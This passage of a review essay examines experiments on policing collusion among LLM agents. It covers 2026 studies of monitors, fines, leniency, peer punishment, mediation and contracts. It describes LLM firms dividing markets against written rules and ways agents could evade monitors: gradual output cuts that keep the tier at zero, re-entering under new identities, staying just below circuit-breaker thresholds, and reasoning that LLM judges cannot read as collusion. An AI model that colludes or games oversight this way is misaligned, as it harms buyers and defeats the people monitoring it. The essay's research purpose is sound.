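If the data cross the thresholds, the Oracle opens a case and the published rules determine the next step. A second program, the Controller, checks that the graph allows this step, carries it out and records it in a log whose entries nobody can change. The first fine takes 35 per cent of a round's profit, the second 75 per cent and the third all of it, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

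Every round, each firm's prompt lists the firm's own standing and its rival's, any penalties, what the monitor looks for and how to recover. One firm run by GPT-5 Mini had paid $3,028.20 in fines by round 25, including a last fine of $1,442. The total equals the sum of 35, 75 and 100 per cent of $1,442, so the Controller had apparently fined the firm once at each rate.

Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm can earn a credit with two consecutive rounds of less concentrated production, which it can spend to lower its fine by one step. It gets no relief while the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, is above 0.65. The index is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, so it is 0.5 when two firms share a product equally and 1 when one firm supplies all of it.

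Dividing the market completely brings each firm $356 more per round, and the first fine would take $630 of its $1,800. Under the deterrence condition, the firm therefore loses by colluding if the chance of a fine is at least 56 per cent. The necessary chance drops to 26 per cent for the second fine and 20 per cent for the third. However, the first offence brings only a warning, which costs the firm nothing.

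### Enforced rules and a written prohibition

The researchers compared three regimes, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, the researchers prohibited collusion, market division and output restriction in the prompt, and added that somebody might monitor the firms' decisions. In the third, the Oracle and the Controller enforced the rules.

To score a run, the researchers calculated how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the competitive benchmark and converted the result into a tier.

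| Tier | Specialisation above benchmark | Or concentration above benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no evidence | None | None |
| 1, mild | Any | Any |
| 2, moderate | Over 25% | Over 15% |
| 3, strong | Over 75% | Over 50% |
| 4, severe | Over 150% | Over 80% |

Tier 0 requires both measures to be at or below the benchmark. A run can also reach tier 3 or 4 at somewhat lower values if both measures are high.

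| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement greatly reduced market division, but no run in any regime reached tier 0. The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. It acted in 81 of the 90 runs, and the first sanction took effect at about round five on average. Because the Controller had to intervene so often, most of the improvement probably came from firms changing course after a warning or a fine rather than being deterred from the start.

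The next table gives the mean tier for each combination of models, with 15 runs per figure.

| Models | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast, both firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini, both firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
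| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Enforcement lowered the tier in all six combinations. The prohibition helped when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast and seems to have backfired when both ran on GPT-5 Mini. Mixed pairs divided the market about as much as identical ones, so using models from different developers did not prevent this here.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the fines, because firms under enforcement also received feedback every round, along with explicit advice to diversify their production. Firms under the written prohibition read the same general text each time. A fourth regime with the feedback and advice but no fines would show how much the fines added.

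### What the tier leaves out

The Oracle checks for concentration and specialisation, which the tier also measures, so a firm that learned only to avoid these signs would improve its score. The table below uses the published costs and price formula to calculate how different production plans would affect buyers.

| Units each firm makes of its cheaper and dearer product | Price | Profit per firm | Tier |
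|---|---|---|---|
| 47 and 27 (competitive benchmark) | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0 |
| 60 and 0 | $70.00 | $1,800 | 4 |
| 80 and 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | 4 |
| 38 and 22 | $70.00 | $1,580 | 0 |
| 42.5 and 42.5 | $57.50 | $1,063 | 0 |

Lin and colleagues often saw the firms produce close to 80 and 5 units. This division counts as severe collusion, yet total output is so high that buyers pay less than under the competitive benchmark. If the firms instead produce 38 and 22 units, they keep their competitive market shares but jointly cut output to the monopoly level. Buyers then pay $70 and each firm earns more than it would by competing, but the tier is 0. The Oracle might notice if both firms cut output in the same round, but not if they did so gradually.

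Lower profits under enforcement do not prove that buyers benefited. If each firm moves from making 80 units of one product and 5 of the other to making 42.5 of each, the price stays the same and the tier falls from 4 to 0. Profits drop by about a quarter, but only because the firm with the higher costs now makes half of each product. Total profits in the experiment fell by 16 per cent, but the main results list no prices. The paper's separate figure for excess profit does not show whether buyers benefited either, because its values match a comparison of profit over a whole run with profit in a single competitive round.

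The firms largely stopped dividing the products between them, but it is unknown whether they also stopped restricting output. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds and that a two-firm market is a narrow test.

The monitor was also present from the first round. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) distinguishes preventing collusion from ending collusion that already exists. Its experiments resume the same saved history under different interventions, so any difference in outcome must come from the intervention rather than from how the collusion began. A similar test of the governance graph would switch the monitor on only after two firms had settled into a division.

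### Why fines worked in one pricing test and not in another

Two other experiments used a market in which two LLM sellers set prices over 300 rounds. Each unit costs the seller $1, the competitive price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price is about $1.93. Each study uses an index on which 0 means competition and 1 means monopoly.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1. The price index was 0.57 without a regulator, 0.24 when the prompt warned of monitoring and 0.08 when a program deducted damages from the sellers' profits. The program multiplied each seller's running total of overcharges by a detection probability that rose with the price. The sellers did not know this formula and saw only their reduced profits. Their notes contained no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. They seem to have found that high prices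 earned them less, which they could do without fearing a penalty.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a much weaker effect. A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 played both sellers and a "Warden" that imposed fines. The index, calculated here from profits, fell from 0.44 to 0.39, a drop well within the margin of error.

The size of the fines can explain this. Without the Warden, a seller earned an average of 27.4 per round, compared with 22.3 under competition, so collusion accounted for about 18 per cent of its profit. The Warden's fines were generally a few per cent of profit, so colluding would still have been profitable even if the Warden had fined every violation. Garra's damages also ended up at about 5 per cent of profit, but only after prices had fallen, and they would have grown again if prices had risen.

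In an economic model by Harrington, which Garra used as a starting point, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price that a cartel eventually settles on. A fixed fine does not affect that price, because charging more does not increase the fine.

Garra's result rests on seven runs per condition, and the wording of the prompt mattered as much as the regulator. Even with no regulator, the index was −0.17 when the prompt encouraged more aggressive experiments and mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Instructions to avoid collusion can also backfire. In the other study, one raised the small model's average price from $1.67 to $1.90 and lowered its profit, leaving both buyers and sellers worse off. Similar instructions worked better on GPT-5.4.

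### Other sanctions and leniency

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, review what a monitor could borrow from competition law. They distinguish three kinds of sanction for AI agents:

- Score penalties lower the reward that an agent receives, possibly for several earlier rounds as well as the current one.
- Capability sanctions remove something the agent uses, such as a communication channel, shared memory or access to a tool.
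- Participation sanctions first keep the agent away from valuable transactions, then exclude it for a time, and finally bar it for good.

The review cites a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which collusion between pricing agents trained by reinforcement learning fell towards zero as the penalty rose. This is weak evidence about how an LLM behaves when it only reads about a penalty in its prompt.

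Competition authorities also offer leniency, under which the first cartel member to confess pays little or no fine. In the European truck cartel, MAN revealed the arrangement and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the other manufacturers paid €2.93 billion between them.

Leniency for agents that report can deter collusion when detection is too rare for fines alone to work. Suppose two agents gain 12 each by colluding, the fine is 30, and the monitor catches them one time in four. The average fine is 7.5, so each agent still gains 4.5 on average. The monitor then promises immunity to the first agent that reports. If its partner stays silent, an agent gains 12 by reporting and an average of 4.5 by staying silent. If its partner reports and the two are equally likely to be first, the agent loses 3 on average by reporting too, compared with 18 by staying silent. Each agent therefore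 does better by reporting, and if both expect this, neither has a reason to collude.

This reasoning assumes a single round. If the coalition could continue, reporting gains the agent 7.5 once but loses it 4.5 in every later round, so two more rounds of collusion are worth more than immunity. Former partners may also retaliate. The review describes a rule by Banerjee meant to remove that fear. The authority guarantees the revenue of the first seller that cuts its price. It pays only if the others then cut theirs to punish that seller, so it pays nothing if the guarantee deters them.

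Idowu and colleagues note that agents could exploit leniency by taking turns to collude and report. They might also accuse innocent competitors, and a monitor may struggle to verify a report based on a model's internal calculations. An agent that drifted into collusion without representing it as collusion would be unable to report it.

### Whom to sanction

A monitor must decide whom to sanction, but coordination among AI agents may have no obvious culprit. In the Cournot market, one firm may specialise in a product because it has lower costs, and the other may then drop that product because it has become unprofitable. This looks like an agreement, although each firm only responded to the other. Idowu and colleagues call this the attribution problem. Agents built on the same model may also act alike because of their shared training.

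A monitor cannot rely on reading the agents' reasoning to tell whether they are colluding. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents*, researchers altered a small model's internal activity and moved its behaviour from almost fully competitive (0.01 on the profit index) to highly collusive (0.78). An LLM judge that read the reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent across that whole range, and six other judges did no better. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) instead tests whether agents enforce an arrangement, which distinguishes a cartel from sellers that happen to charge high prices.

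Sanctions are also hard to enforce because a developer can easily copy, reset or slightly modify an agent and present it as new. The effective penalty therefore can't exceed what a new identity costs. If a defector owes 24 tokens but can return under another name for 5, it will do that, and a monitor that catches half of all defectors will impose an average loss of only 2.5 tokens.

A deposit that agents pay on joining and lose when caught restores the penalty. *Sticky Collusion* cites work in which such deposits reduced collusion among embodied agents. Deposits also burden honest newcomers, who need the money before they have earned anything and could lose it if the monitor raises a false alarm.

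Overly harsh sanctions can discourage useful cooperation, which may look much like collusion in the data. A monitor that lowers its thresholds to catch more cartels will usually also catch more agents that were only dividing work sensibly.

### Audits of agents that cannot adapt

*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) measured the drawbacks of several forms of oversight. In its simulation, agents propose interactions to one another, and a formula uses visible signs to estimate the probability that each interaction is harmful. "Toxicity" is the average of this probability over the interactions that go ahead, and "welfare" is the agents' combined payoffs.

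| What the researchers raised | From | To | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an audit | 0 | 50% | 0.299 to 0.300 | 111.9 to 106.7 |
| Tax on transactions | 0 | 30% | 0.294 to 0.313 | 136.2 to 72.4 |
| Share of expected harm charged to the agents | 0 | 100% | 0.315 throughout | 262.1 to −67.5 |

In Aiersilan and Savitt's simulation, audits and penalties made the agents poorer but no safer. They suggest that audits may already deter at low rates or that the penalties were too weak. A simpler explanation, which they acknowledge as a limitation, is that the agents follow scripts and cannot change their behaviour in response to a penalty, so no fine could have deterred them. The simulation shows how much poorer sanctions make agents when deterrence fails, but it offers no evidence on whether LLM agents would respond to sanctions.

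The paper also reports that strict governance left toxicity at 0.300 but reduced welfare by 40 per cent compared with no governance. The two scenarios used different mixes of agents and different payoffs, so governance alone may not account for the drop.

A "circuit breaker" temporarily freezes an agent when its toxicity exceeds a threshold. This can work on scripted agents because it removes them instead of trying to change them. Toxicity was lowest, at 0.300, with a threshold of 0.35. It was higher with a looser threshold of 0.80 (0.327) and with a stricter one of 0.20 (0.335), which also cut welfare to 38. Freezing more agents is therefore not always safer. In another scenario, some agents followed a script that kept them just below the threshold, and toxicity rose to 0.353.

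### Agents that do not remember being punished

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a set of rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Because an agent without memory may not know that it is under sanction, Johnson concludes that the system has to enforce sanctions by restricting access and cannot count on the agent learning from them.

But deterrence does not strictly require memory. An agent has to know the rule and the penalty for breaking it when it makes a decision, and a prompt can include both. The firms in *Institutional AI* received their standing and past fines in every prompt, and their responses suggest that a written record can replace memory. An agent with neither memory nor such a record cannot learn from punishment, which may also have been a problem in Teo's experiment on peer punishment.

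For sanctions to work, the agent must also take later penalties into account. A model instructed to maximise a firm's long-run profit has a reason to avoid next week's fine, but a model that handles a single task and then stops has no such reason unless its instructions provide one. Its operator still has a lasting interest, so the monitor can fine the operator or threaten to exclude all of the operator's agents. Johnson's protocol notifies the operator at the higher levels of sanction and lets both agents and operators look up their status.

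If neither the agent nor its operator responds, the monitor can still limit the damage by excluding the agent. Suppose an agent defects in every round and costs the others 8 tokens each time, or 80 over ten rounds. If the monitor has a 50 per cent chance of catching it each round and then excludes it permanently, the agent defects about twice on average before it is excluded, and the damage falls to about 16 tokens. False alarms do a lot of harm here too. A 10 per cent chance of wrongly excluding a compliant agent in each round would remove about two thirds of compliant agents within ten rounds.

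Johnson therefore separates broken agents from hostile ones, treating random errors, such as duplicate submissions or badly formatted answers, as signs of a fault and consistent bias as a sign of intent. The protocol quarantines a faulty agent, so its votes count for less and its contributions wait longer for review. The agent can return to full participation once somebody repairs it, but if the repair doesn't happen in time, the ordinary sanctions apply. Johnson's simulation of 100 agents never triggered the graduated sanctions, so this part of the design is untested.

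Containment also has to cover every copy of an agent. If an operator runs 50 agents with the same model and prompt, excluding one leaves 49 that will probably do the same thing. The monitor would have to suspend every agent with that configuration, so a single false alarm would shut out all 50.

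## Does central or peer enforcement work better?

The experiments on peer punishment and on central monitors used different games, models and payoffs, so their results can't show which works better. Ng and Shen (2026) did test both in the same simulated market, in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. Traders earned almost twice as much under a central regulator as when they could pay to punish one another. But traders that could cut off a bad partner for free, which is also peer enforcement, did slightly better than those under the regulator. A neutral mediator that made cheating impossible did better still. Each of these results comes from a single run.

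### One market under eight sets of rules

The market had three goods and 18 traders, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3. Each trader could make only one good and lost 1 point for each unit it made. It earned 3 points for every unit it consumed of the other two goods and nothing for consuming its own. A trader that made two units and swapped them for one unit of each of the other two goods therefore gained a net 4 points. A fifth of any unused stock spoiled at the start of each round, so traders did not benefit from hoarding.

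Traders bartered with seven to nine neighbours. A trader that received an offer could accept it, refuse it, or defect by taking the goods and sending nothing back. The prompt told traders that they had no loyalty to anyone and should maximise their own points. It also listed how often each past partner had defected.

The 18 traders were the only participants in the market for the first 50 of 200 rounds. Ng and Shen then added programs that always defected: four in round 51, four more in round 101 and another eight in round 151, when they made up 16 of the 34 participants.

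Traders could always send private and public messages. One run added nothing to this, and the other seven each added one mechanism:

- Central regulator: a program watched all traders and penalised them by fixed rules.
- Peer sanctions: a trader could spend points to punish another, which lost 3 points for each point spent. The target did not learn who had punished it, but every trader saw an announcement.
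- Link-cutting: traders could drop neighbours and request new ones, with public reputation scores to guide them.
- Reputation: traders saw the scores but could not change their neighbours.
- Complaints: a trader paid 1 point to accuse another. If the records confirmed the accusation, the accused lost 5 points and the victim received 3. If they did not, the accuser lost 2 more.
- Contracts: two traders could sign an agreement to deliver, and a trader that broke it paid the other 6 points.
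- Mediation: two traders could hand a trade to a neutral program, which exchanged the goods for them.

The regulator was a version of the governance graph from *Institutional AI*. Every round, it checked each trader for four signals:

- It had defected in more than 40 per cent of its trades over the last five rounds.
- It had defected on the same partner at least three times in five rounds.
- It had produced less than half the normal amount for three rounds in a row.
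- It had completed fewer than two trades in five rounds.

Any one of these signals triggered the penalties, which rose from a warning to fines of 2, 4 and 6 points and then to a three-round ban on producing and trading. After two rounds without a signal, a trader's penalty level went back down.

The table shows the average points per honest trader. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when all traders earn the same. The paper's text gives the coefficient for only two runs.

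| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no defectors | Rounds 151–200, 16 defectors | All 200 rounds | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 | 0.221 |
| Link-cutting | 339 | 336 | 1,352 | – |
| Central regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 | 0.068 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 | – |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 | – |
| Reputation | 283 | 256 | 1,105 | – |
| Complaints | 206 | 189 | 852 | – |
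| Peer sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 | – |

Ng and Shen's baseline does not support their premise that self-interested agents drift into mutual defection unless a formal mechanism stops them. With communication only, honest traders earned just 11 per cent less in the last 50 rounds than in the first 50, even though almost half of the participants always defected in the last 50. The honest traders remembered who had cheated them and could refuse to deal with that partner again. Refusal is a peer sanction that costs almost nothing, and it was available in all eight runs.

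The middle of the ranking could easily change in a second run. Ng and Shen later repeated the mediation run with six versions of a more sophisticated attacker, and honest traders' earnings ranged from 1,350 to 1,773. The first version was supposed to do damage but raised earnings by 217 points, which is more than the difference between mediation and link-cutting and almost three times the regulator's lead over communication only. Peer sanctions ended 524 points below communication only, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

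### What the regulator added

Before the defectors arrived, traders earned exactly as much with the regulator as without it. In the last 50 rounds, they earned 13 per cent more with it. We would expect this pattern from a monitor that restrains defectors and rarely harms honest traders.

The run is still poor evidence that fines deter cheating because the defectors followed a script, as in Aiersilan and Savitt's simulation. Only the ban could stop them, and each ban lasted three rounds. A more careful defector could have avoided all penalties by cheating in two of every five trades and spreading the losses among its partners.

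Two of the four signals also had nothing to do with cheating. An honest trader could be fined because others avoided it or because it had turned down risky offers. Pressure on every trader to keep producing and trading may explain why earnings were so equal under the regulator.

### Why peer sanctions came last

Ng and Shen blame second-order free-riding. In their view, a self-interested trader had too little reason to give up 1 point of its own to take 3 from a defector, so traders left the punishing to others.

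This could explain why sanctions failed to help, but not why they did harm. Traders that declined to punish would have differed from traders with communication only in having one unused option, so they should have earned about the same, 1,209 points. They earned 43 per cent less. The shortfall was already 41 per cent in the first 50 rounds, before there were any scripted defectors to punish, and stayed between 41 and 46 per cent in every later stage.

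Traders would have got this result if they had punished one another heavily. Each point spent on punishment destroys four in total. In the first 50 rounds, the shortfall was 129 points per trader, or about 2.6 a round. Traders would have lost that much if each had spent an average of about 0.65 points a round on punishment and trade had otherwise continued as normal.

The paper gives no count of sanctions, so we cannot confirm this. Fear of anonymous punishment might instead have made traders more cautious. An experiment could test this explanation by showing traders the sanction but secretly making it harmless. If earnings still fell, the threat alone would be lowering them.

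The complaints run has the same problem. Ng and Shen say that the filing fee and the fine for false accusations kept traders from complaining. But traders that never complained would have lost nothing to either, and earnings in this run were already 35 per cent below the baseline before the scripted defectors arrived. Every complaint destroys 3 points, whatever the verdict. If the adjudicator upholds it, the two sides lose 6 points between them and the victim gets 3 back. If not, the accuser loses 3.

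We do not know whom the traders punished, if they punished one another at all. Some models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* punished the most generous members of their group. Anonymity protects punishers from revenge, whether or not they had cause to punish. Traders also had no way to reward a good partner, although every model that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested preferred rewards to punishment.

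### Making defection impossible

Unlike a fine, mediation removes the opportunity to defect. Before the first round, traders proposed designs for the mediator and voted on them. Each design specified what the mediator would do if both sides handed it a trade, and what it would do if only one did. The mediator could carry out the trade as proposed, split the difference between unequal offers, or cancel. When both sides used the mediator, neither could withhold its goods.

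Traders handed 58 per cent of their trades to a mediator, and none of the remaining trades ended in defection. Ng and Shen suggest that the option of mediation discouraged cheating even when traders did not use it. Traders may also have dealt directly only with partners they already trusted.

Two features of the design favoured mediation. The prompt described the mediator as the trader's "strongest tool against defection" and advised using it with any partner that had cheated before, so some of the benefit may have come from the advice. The mediator was also free, and a fee of about 1.3 points per mediated trade would have cancelled its lead over communication.

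The most damaging of the later attackers were run by an LLM and tried to turn honest traders against one another. They sent 1,099 private messages that cited a real trade and added a suspicion nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They also made 766 bait offers. Honest traders' earnings fell by 13 per cent, to 1,350. Ng and Shen call mediation robust on this evidence, but their own definition of robustness requires a comparison with an unprotected market under the same attack. They did not run that comparison or test the regulator against these attackers.

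### Rules from a vote and rules from a search

The market's regulator enforced rules that the researchers had written. *Internal vs. External*, from May 2026, compared two other ways of making rules. In one, the agents proposed amendments every ten turns and adopted them by majority vote. In the other, a search program repeatedly asked an LLM to revise a set of rules, tested each version in simulation and kept those that scored well. The agents then received the resulting rules as a fixed text.

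Groups of six agents, all running on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, played three games:

- In a grid world, two teams gathered resources for building projects and could attack or rob each other.
- In a public goods game, players received 10 tokens a round and could spend 1 token to take 3 from another player.
- In a trading game, agents exchanged resources to meet private goals.

An overseer regularly removed the agent that had contributed least, owned least or made least progress, depending on the game. The score rises with productivity and survival and falls with conflict, with a practical maximum of about 0.6. Each figure in the table is the average of ten runs. Three games under three kinds of rules make 90 runs, and tests with different multipliers in the public goods game add another 90.

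| Game | No rules | Voted rules | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods, multiplier 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, multiplier 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, multiplier 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The searched rules clearly outperformed the voted rules in the grid world and the ordinary public goods game, but made no significant difference in trading. The searched rules for public goods were to contribute all 10 tokens, announce this every round, and spend 1 token on punishing anyone who had contributed less. The paper attributes much of the advantage to punishment, which the voted rules never included.

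Under the searched rules, however, the players followed the instruction to contribute, so there was hardly anyone to punish. Average productivity was 0.744, on a scale where 1 means that all six players earn the cooperative maximum for the whole game. Perfect cooperation would have scored only 0.75, because the overseer removed a player every ten rounds. The threat of punishment may have helped, but nobody tested the same rules without it.

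Players without rules seem to have punished one another. The paper's appendix lists zero conflict, defined as tokens spent on punishment, for every run of this game, but its earnings figures contradict this. With a multiplier of 1, contributions neither create nor destroy tokens, so only punishment should make the group poorer. Groups without rules lost about 13 per cent of their income, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for groups with voted rules and almost nothing for groups told to punish free-riders.

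A 13 per cent loss corresponds to each player spending about a third of a token per round on punishment. The published scores, which include a deduction for conflict, imply the same amount. This makes it more plausible that the traders in the market also used their sanctions, although they ran on a different model.

The paper concludes that a self-governing group is reluctant to authorise sanctions against its own members, because there was no peer punishment in any of the 30 voting runs. But 29 of the 30 groups did adopt penalties. They wrote, for example, that contributions below a minimum would be "automatically adjusted", and assumed that the system would do it. The agents had voted for central enforcement, but no program carried it out. The count of 30 also overstates the evidence, because only the ten public goods groups had an action designed for punishment. Agents could attack and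 steal in the grid world, but could do neither in the trading game.

The last row of the table shows how a fixed rule can fail. With a multiplier of 0.75, six players who contribute 10 tokens each get back only 7.5 each, so they would do better to keep their tokens. The searched rules still required full contributions and came last. The score understates the loss because it measures earnings against a benchmark that falls with the multiplier. Players under these rules earned half as much as they had at a multiplier of 1.5, but their score hardly changed.

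Agents that voted on their rules could take the current multiplier into account. But most of their lead in this case came from not having to follow the harmful instruction, since groups without any rules also beat groups with searched rules. The paper proposes starting with searched rules and letting agents amend them, but did not test this combination.

### Mediation and contracts in simpler games

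*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mechanisms for sustaining cooperation in four short games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. Six models played in every combination, each told to maximise its own points. Without any of the mechanisms, all the recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first.

In two of the mechanisms, repetition and reputation, the players themselves had to respond to defection. Under repetition, they met the same partner again and remembered the last three rounds. Under reputation, they changed partners but could see a new partner's history. In the other two, mediation and contracts, a program carried out what the players had agreed. The comparison did not include fines from a regulator or peer punishment that lowers the punisher's own payoff.

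A mediator can make cooperation rational in a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from Kundu and colleagues' experiment. Suppose the mediator publicly commits to cooperate for both players if both delegate their decisions to it, and to defect for a player that delegates alone. A player then earns the following.

| The player's choice | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
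| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the partner delegates too. A contract can also make cooperation the better choice by changing the payoffs. If a lone defector must give its partner 2 points, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does.

Tewolde and colleagues had every player propose a mediator or a contract, then put the proposals to a vote. The scores below are averages across all four games, where 0 means universal defection and 1 means full cooperation. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

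| Mechanism | Who responds to defection | Score, all models mixed | Score after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | Players | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | Players | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | Players | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | Program | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Program | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Enforcement by an outside program clearly helped when strong and weak models played together. Once users had moved to the better-performing models, repeated play worked almost as well without such a program. The need for a central enforcer may therefore depend on which other models are in the population. Theory does not predict this ranking. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can sustain cooperation among rational players, provided further rounds are likely enough for the mechanisms that need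 them, but that mutual defection is also stable under all of them.

Reputation did badly because models punished bad records without rewarding good ones. They defected against 80 to 100 per cent of partners that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Extra information about partners' earlier partners made results worse. In the market, traders with public reputation scores earned slightly less than traders with communication only.

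Contracts produced a high average score, but the gains were unequal. Contracts move points between players, so one player can end up with more than full cooperation would give it. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. According to Tewolde and colleagues, Claude was sometimes too generous to models that defected.

### Why contracts did worse in the market

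In *CoopEval*, the players needed only one good proposal. They chose a single contract by vote and nearly always accepted it, and a program then made the payments without further negotiation. The market's traders had to propose, review and sign a separate contract for each deal. Of the 4,817 contracts they proposed, 30 per cent were rejected or expired without an answer.

Traders or scripted defectors (the paper does not specify which) also broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due. A trader that failed to deliver saved the production cost of 1 point per unit but paid a penalty of 6 points, so breaking a contract saved points only when the delivery was more than six units. Some traders may have broken contracts because they had run out of goods, and once they had run out, no penalty could make them deliver.

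The two settings also differed in how much agents cooperated without contracts. In *CoopEval*, agents barely cooperated without a mechanism, so contracts could increase cooperation a great deal. Honest traders in the market already cooperated fairly well, and contracts mainly added steps for them to complete.

Ng and Shen describe a collapse in trade under contracting, since traders completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 with communication only. But earnings fell by only 7 per cent, so the contracted trades must have been much larger or the count must have left out some deliveries. In the last 50 rounds, when defectors were most common, traders with contracts earned slightly more than those with communication only (287 points against 283). Contracts seem to have hurt traders when traders were honest and made little difference when many were defectors.

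### What a contract cannot cover

Even a contract that everyone signs can only depend on things that somebody can check. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, studied how much this limits cooperation. Suppose the world can be in different states ω, and a contract cannot tell some of them apart although they call for different actions. The loss under a mechanism *M* is then

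Δ(M) = E[W*(ω) − W(M, ω)]

where W* is the highest total payoff possible and W(M, ω) is the highest that self-interested agents can reach when each does what is best for itself. E is the average over all states. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss is above zero for every mechanism they consider.

The proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that under each mechanism there is some chance of a state in which self-interested agents would not choose the best outcome. If so, the average outcome must fall short of the best. The result's practical importance depends on how often the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues say that it fails when a contract can cover everything relevant, or when unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. The conference abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* claims only that no "common" mechanism can eliminate the loss.

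Agents that value the group's total payoff can close the gap. In the paper's model, such an agent maximises

u + λW

where *u* is its own payoff, *W* is the total and λ is the weight it gives to the total. Suppose two agents write software together, and a contract can check whether each delivers code but not how carefully it worked. Careful work costs an agent 3 points and gives each of the two a benefit of 2. The agent loses 1 point by being careful, while the pair gains 1. A self-interested agent will therefore be careless, but one with λ above 1 will be careful without any contract.

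Huang and colleagues tested five models in games with this kind of hidden effort. The table shows what percentage of the possible gain the players achieved in the prisoner's dilemma version.

| Instruction to the agents | No contract | Agreement without enforcement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| Neither instruction | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Maximise the group's total | 100% | 100% | 100% |

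With enforced contracts, selfish agents chose the cooperative action 82 per cent of the time but mostly put in little effort. When the game had no hidden effort, enforced contracts left a gap of only 16 points, which was not statistically significant.

The result in the bottom row was close to inevitable, because agents that follow an instruction to maximise the total will choose the best outcome if they can find it. The middle row is more informative, because agents with no instruction to be selfish or generous reached almost 90 per cent after discussing and approving an agreement that nobody enforced. In this game, the shortfall that remained under contracts came largely from telling agents to be selfish.

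Generous agents are also easy to exploit. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that one selfish agent can make cooperation collapse, and suggest that agents check one another's code before working together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* adds that generous instructions or training help only if developers and users choose to adopt them. A group that admits other people's agents cannot be sure that their developers and users have done so.

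Enforcing a badly written rule can do harm. Huang and colleagues also had agents write contracts for fishing a shared lake. When the stock regrew at a known rate, groups with enforced contracts gained less in total than groups with none, because they set their catch limits too low. They revised an inefficient contract in only 12 per cent of the rounds in which it was holding them back. Even with enforcement, selfish agents tried to exceed the limit in 28 per cent of rounds, compared with 39 per cent when nobody enforced it.

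A central monitor cannot fine careless work that it cannot detect, and contracts have the same limitation. An agent that has to build on a partner's code may notice careless work long before the monitor does. Peers could therefore be more useful as witnesses than as punishers, provided they report what they see and do not accuse the innocent.

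## Can agents be trusted to report one another?

In a mixed form of enforcement, members of a group watch one another and report violations, and a central body decides what to do about each report. The central body does not have to watch everyone, and second-order free-riding matters less because agents can report with a few words instead of spending tokens. But agents may falsely accuse competitors to get rid of them.

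Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what agents do with this power in three simulated settings:

- Social media: 16, 32 or 64 agents each advertise a product. In every round, 64 simulated users vote for the post they like best, and an agent earns one point per vote.
- Chatbots: 16, 32 or 64 agents meet in random pairs and answer the same request. Five simulated users compare the answers, and the winner earns one point.
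- Fishery: between 4 and 20 agents fish in one lake. Each may take up to 100 fish a round and earns a point per fish.

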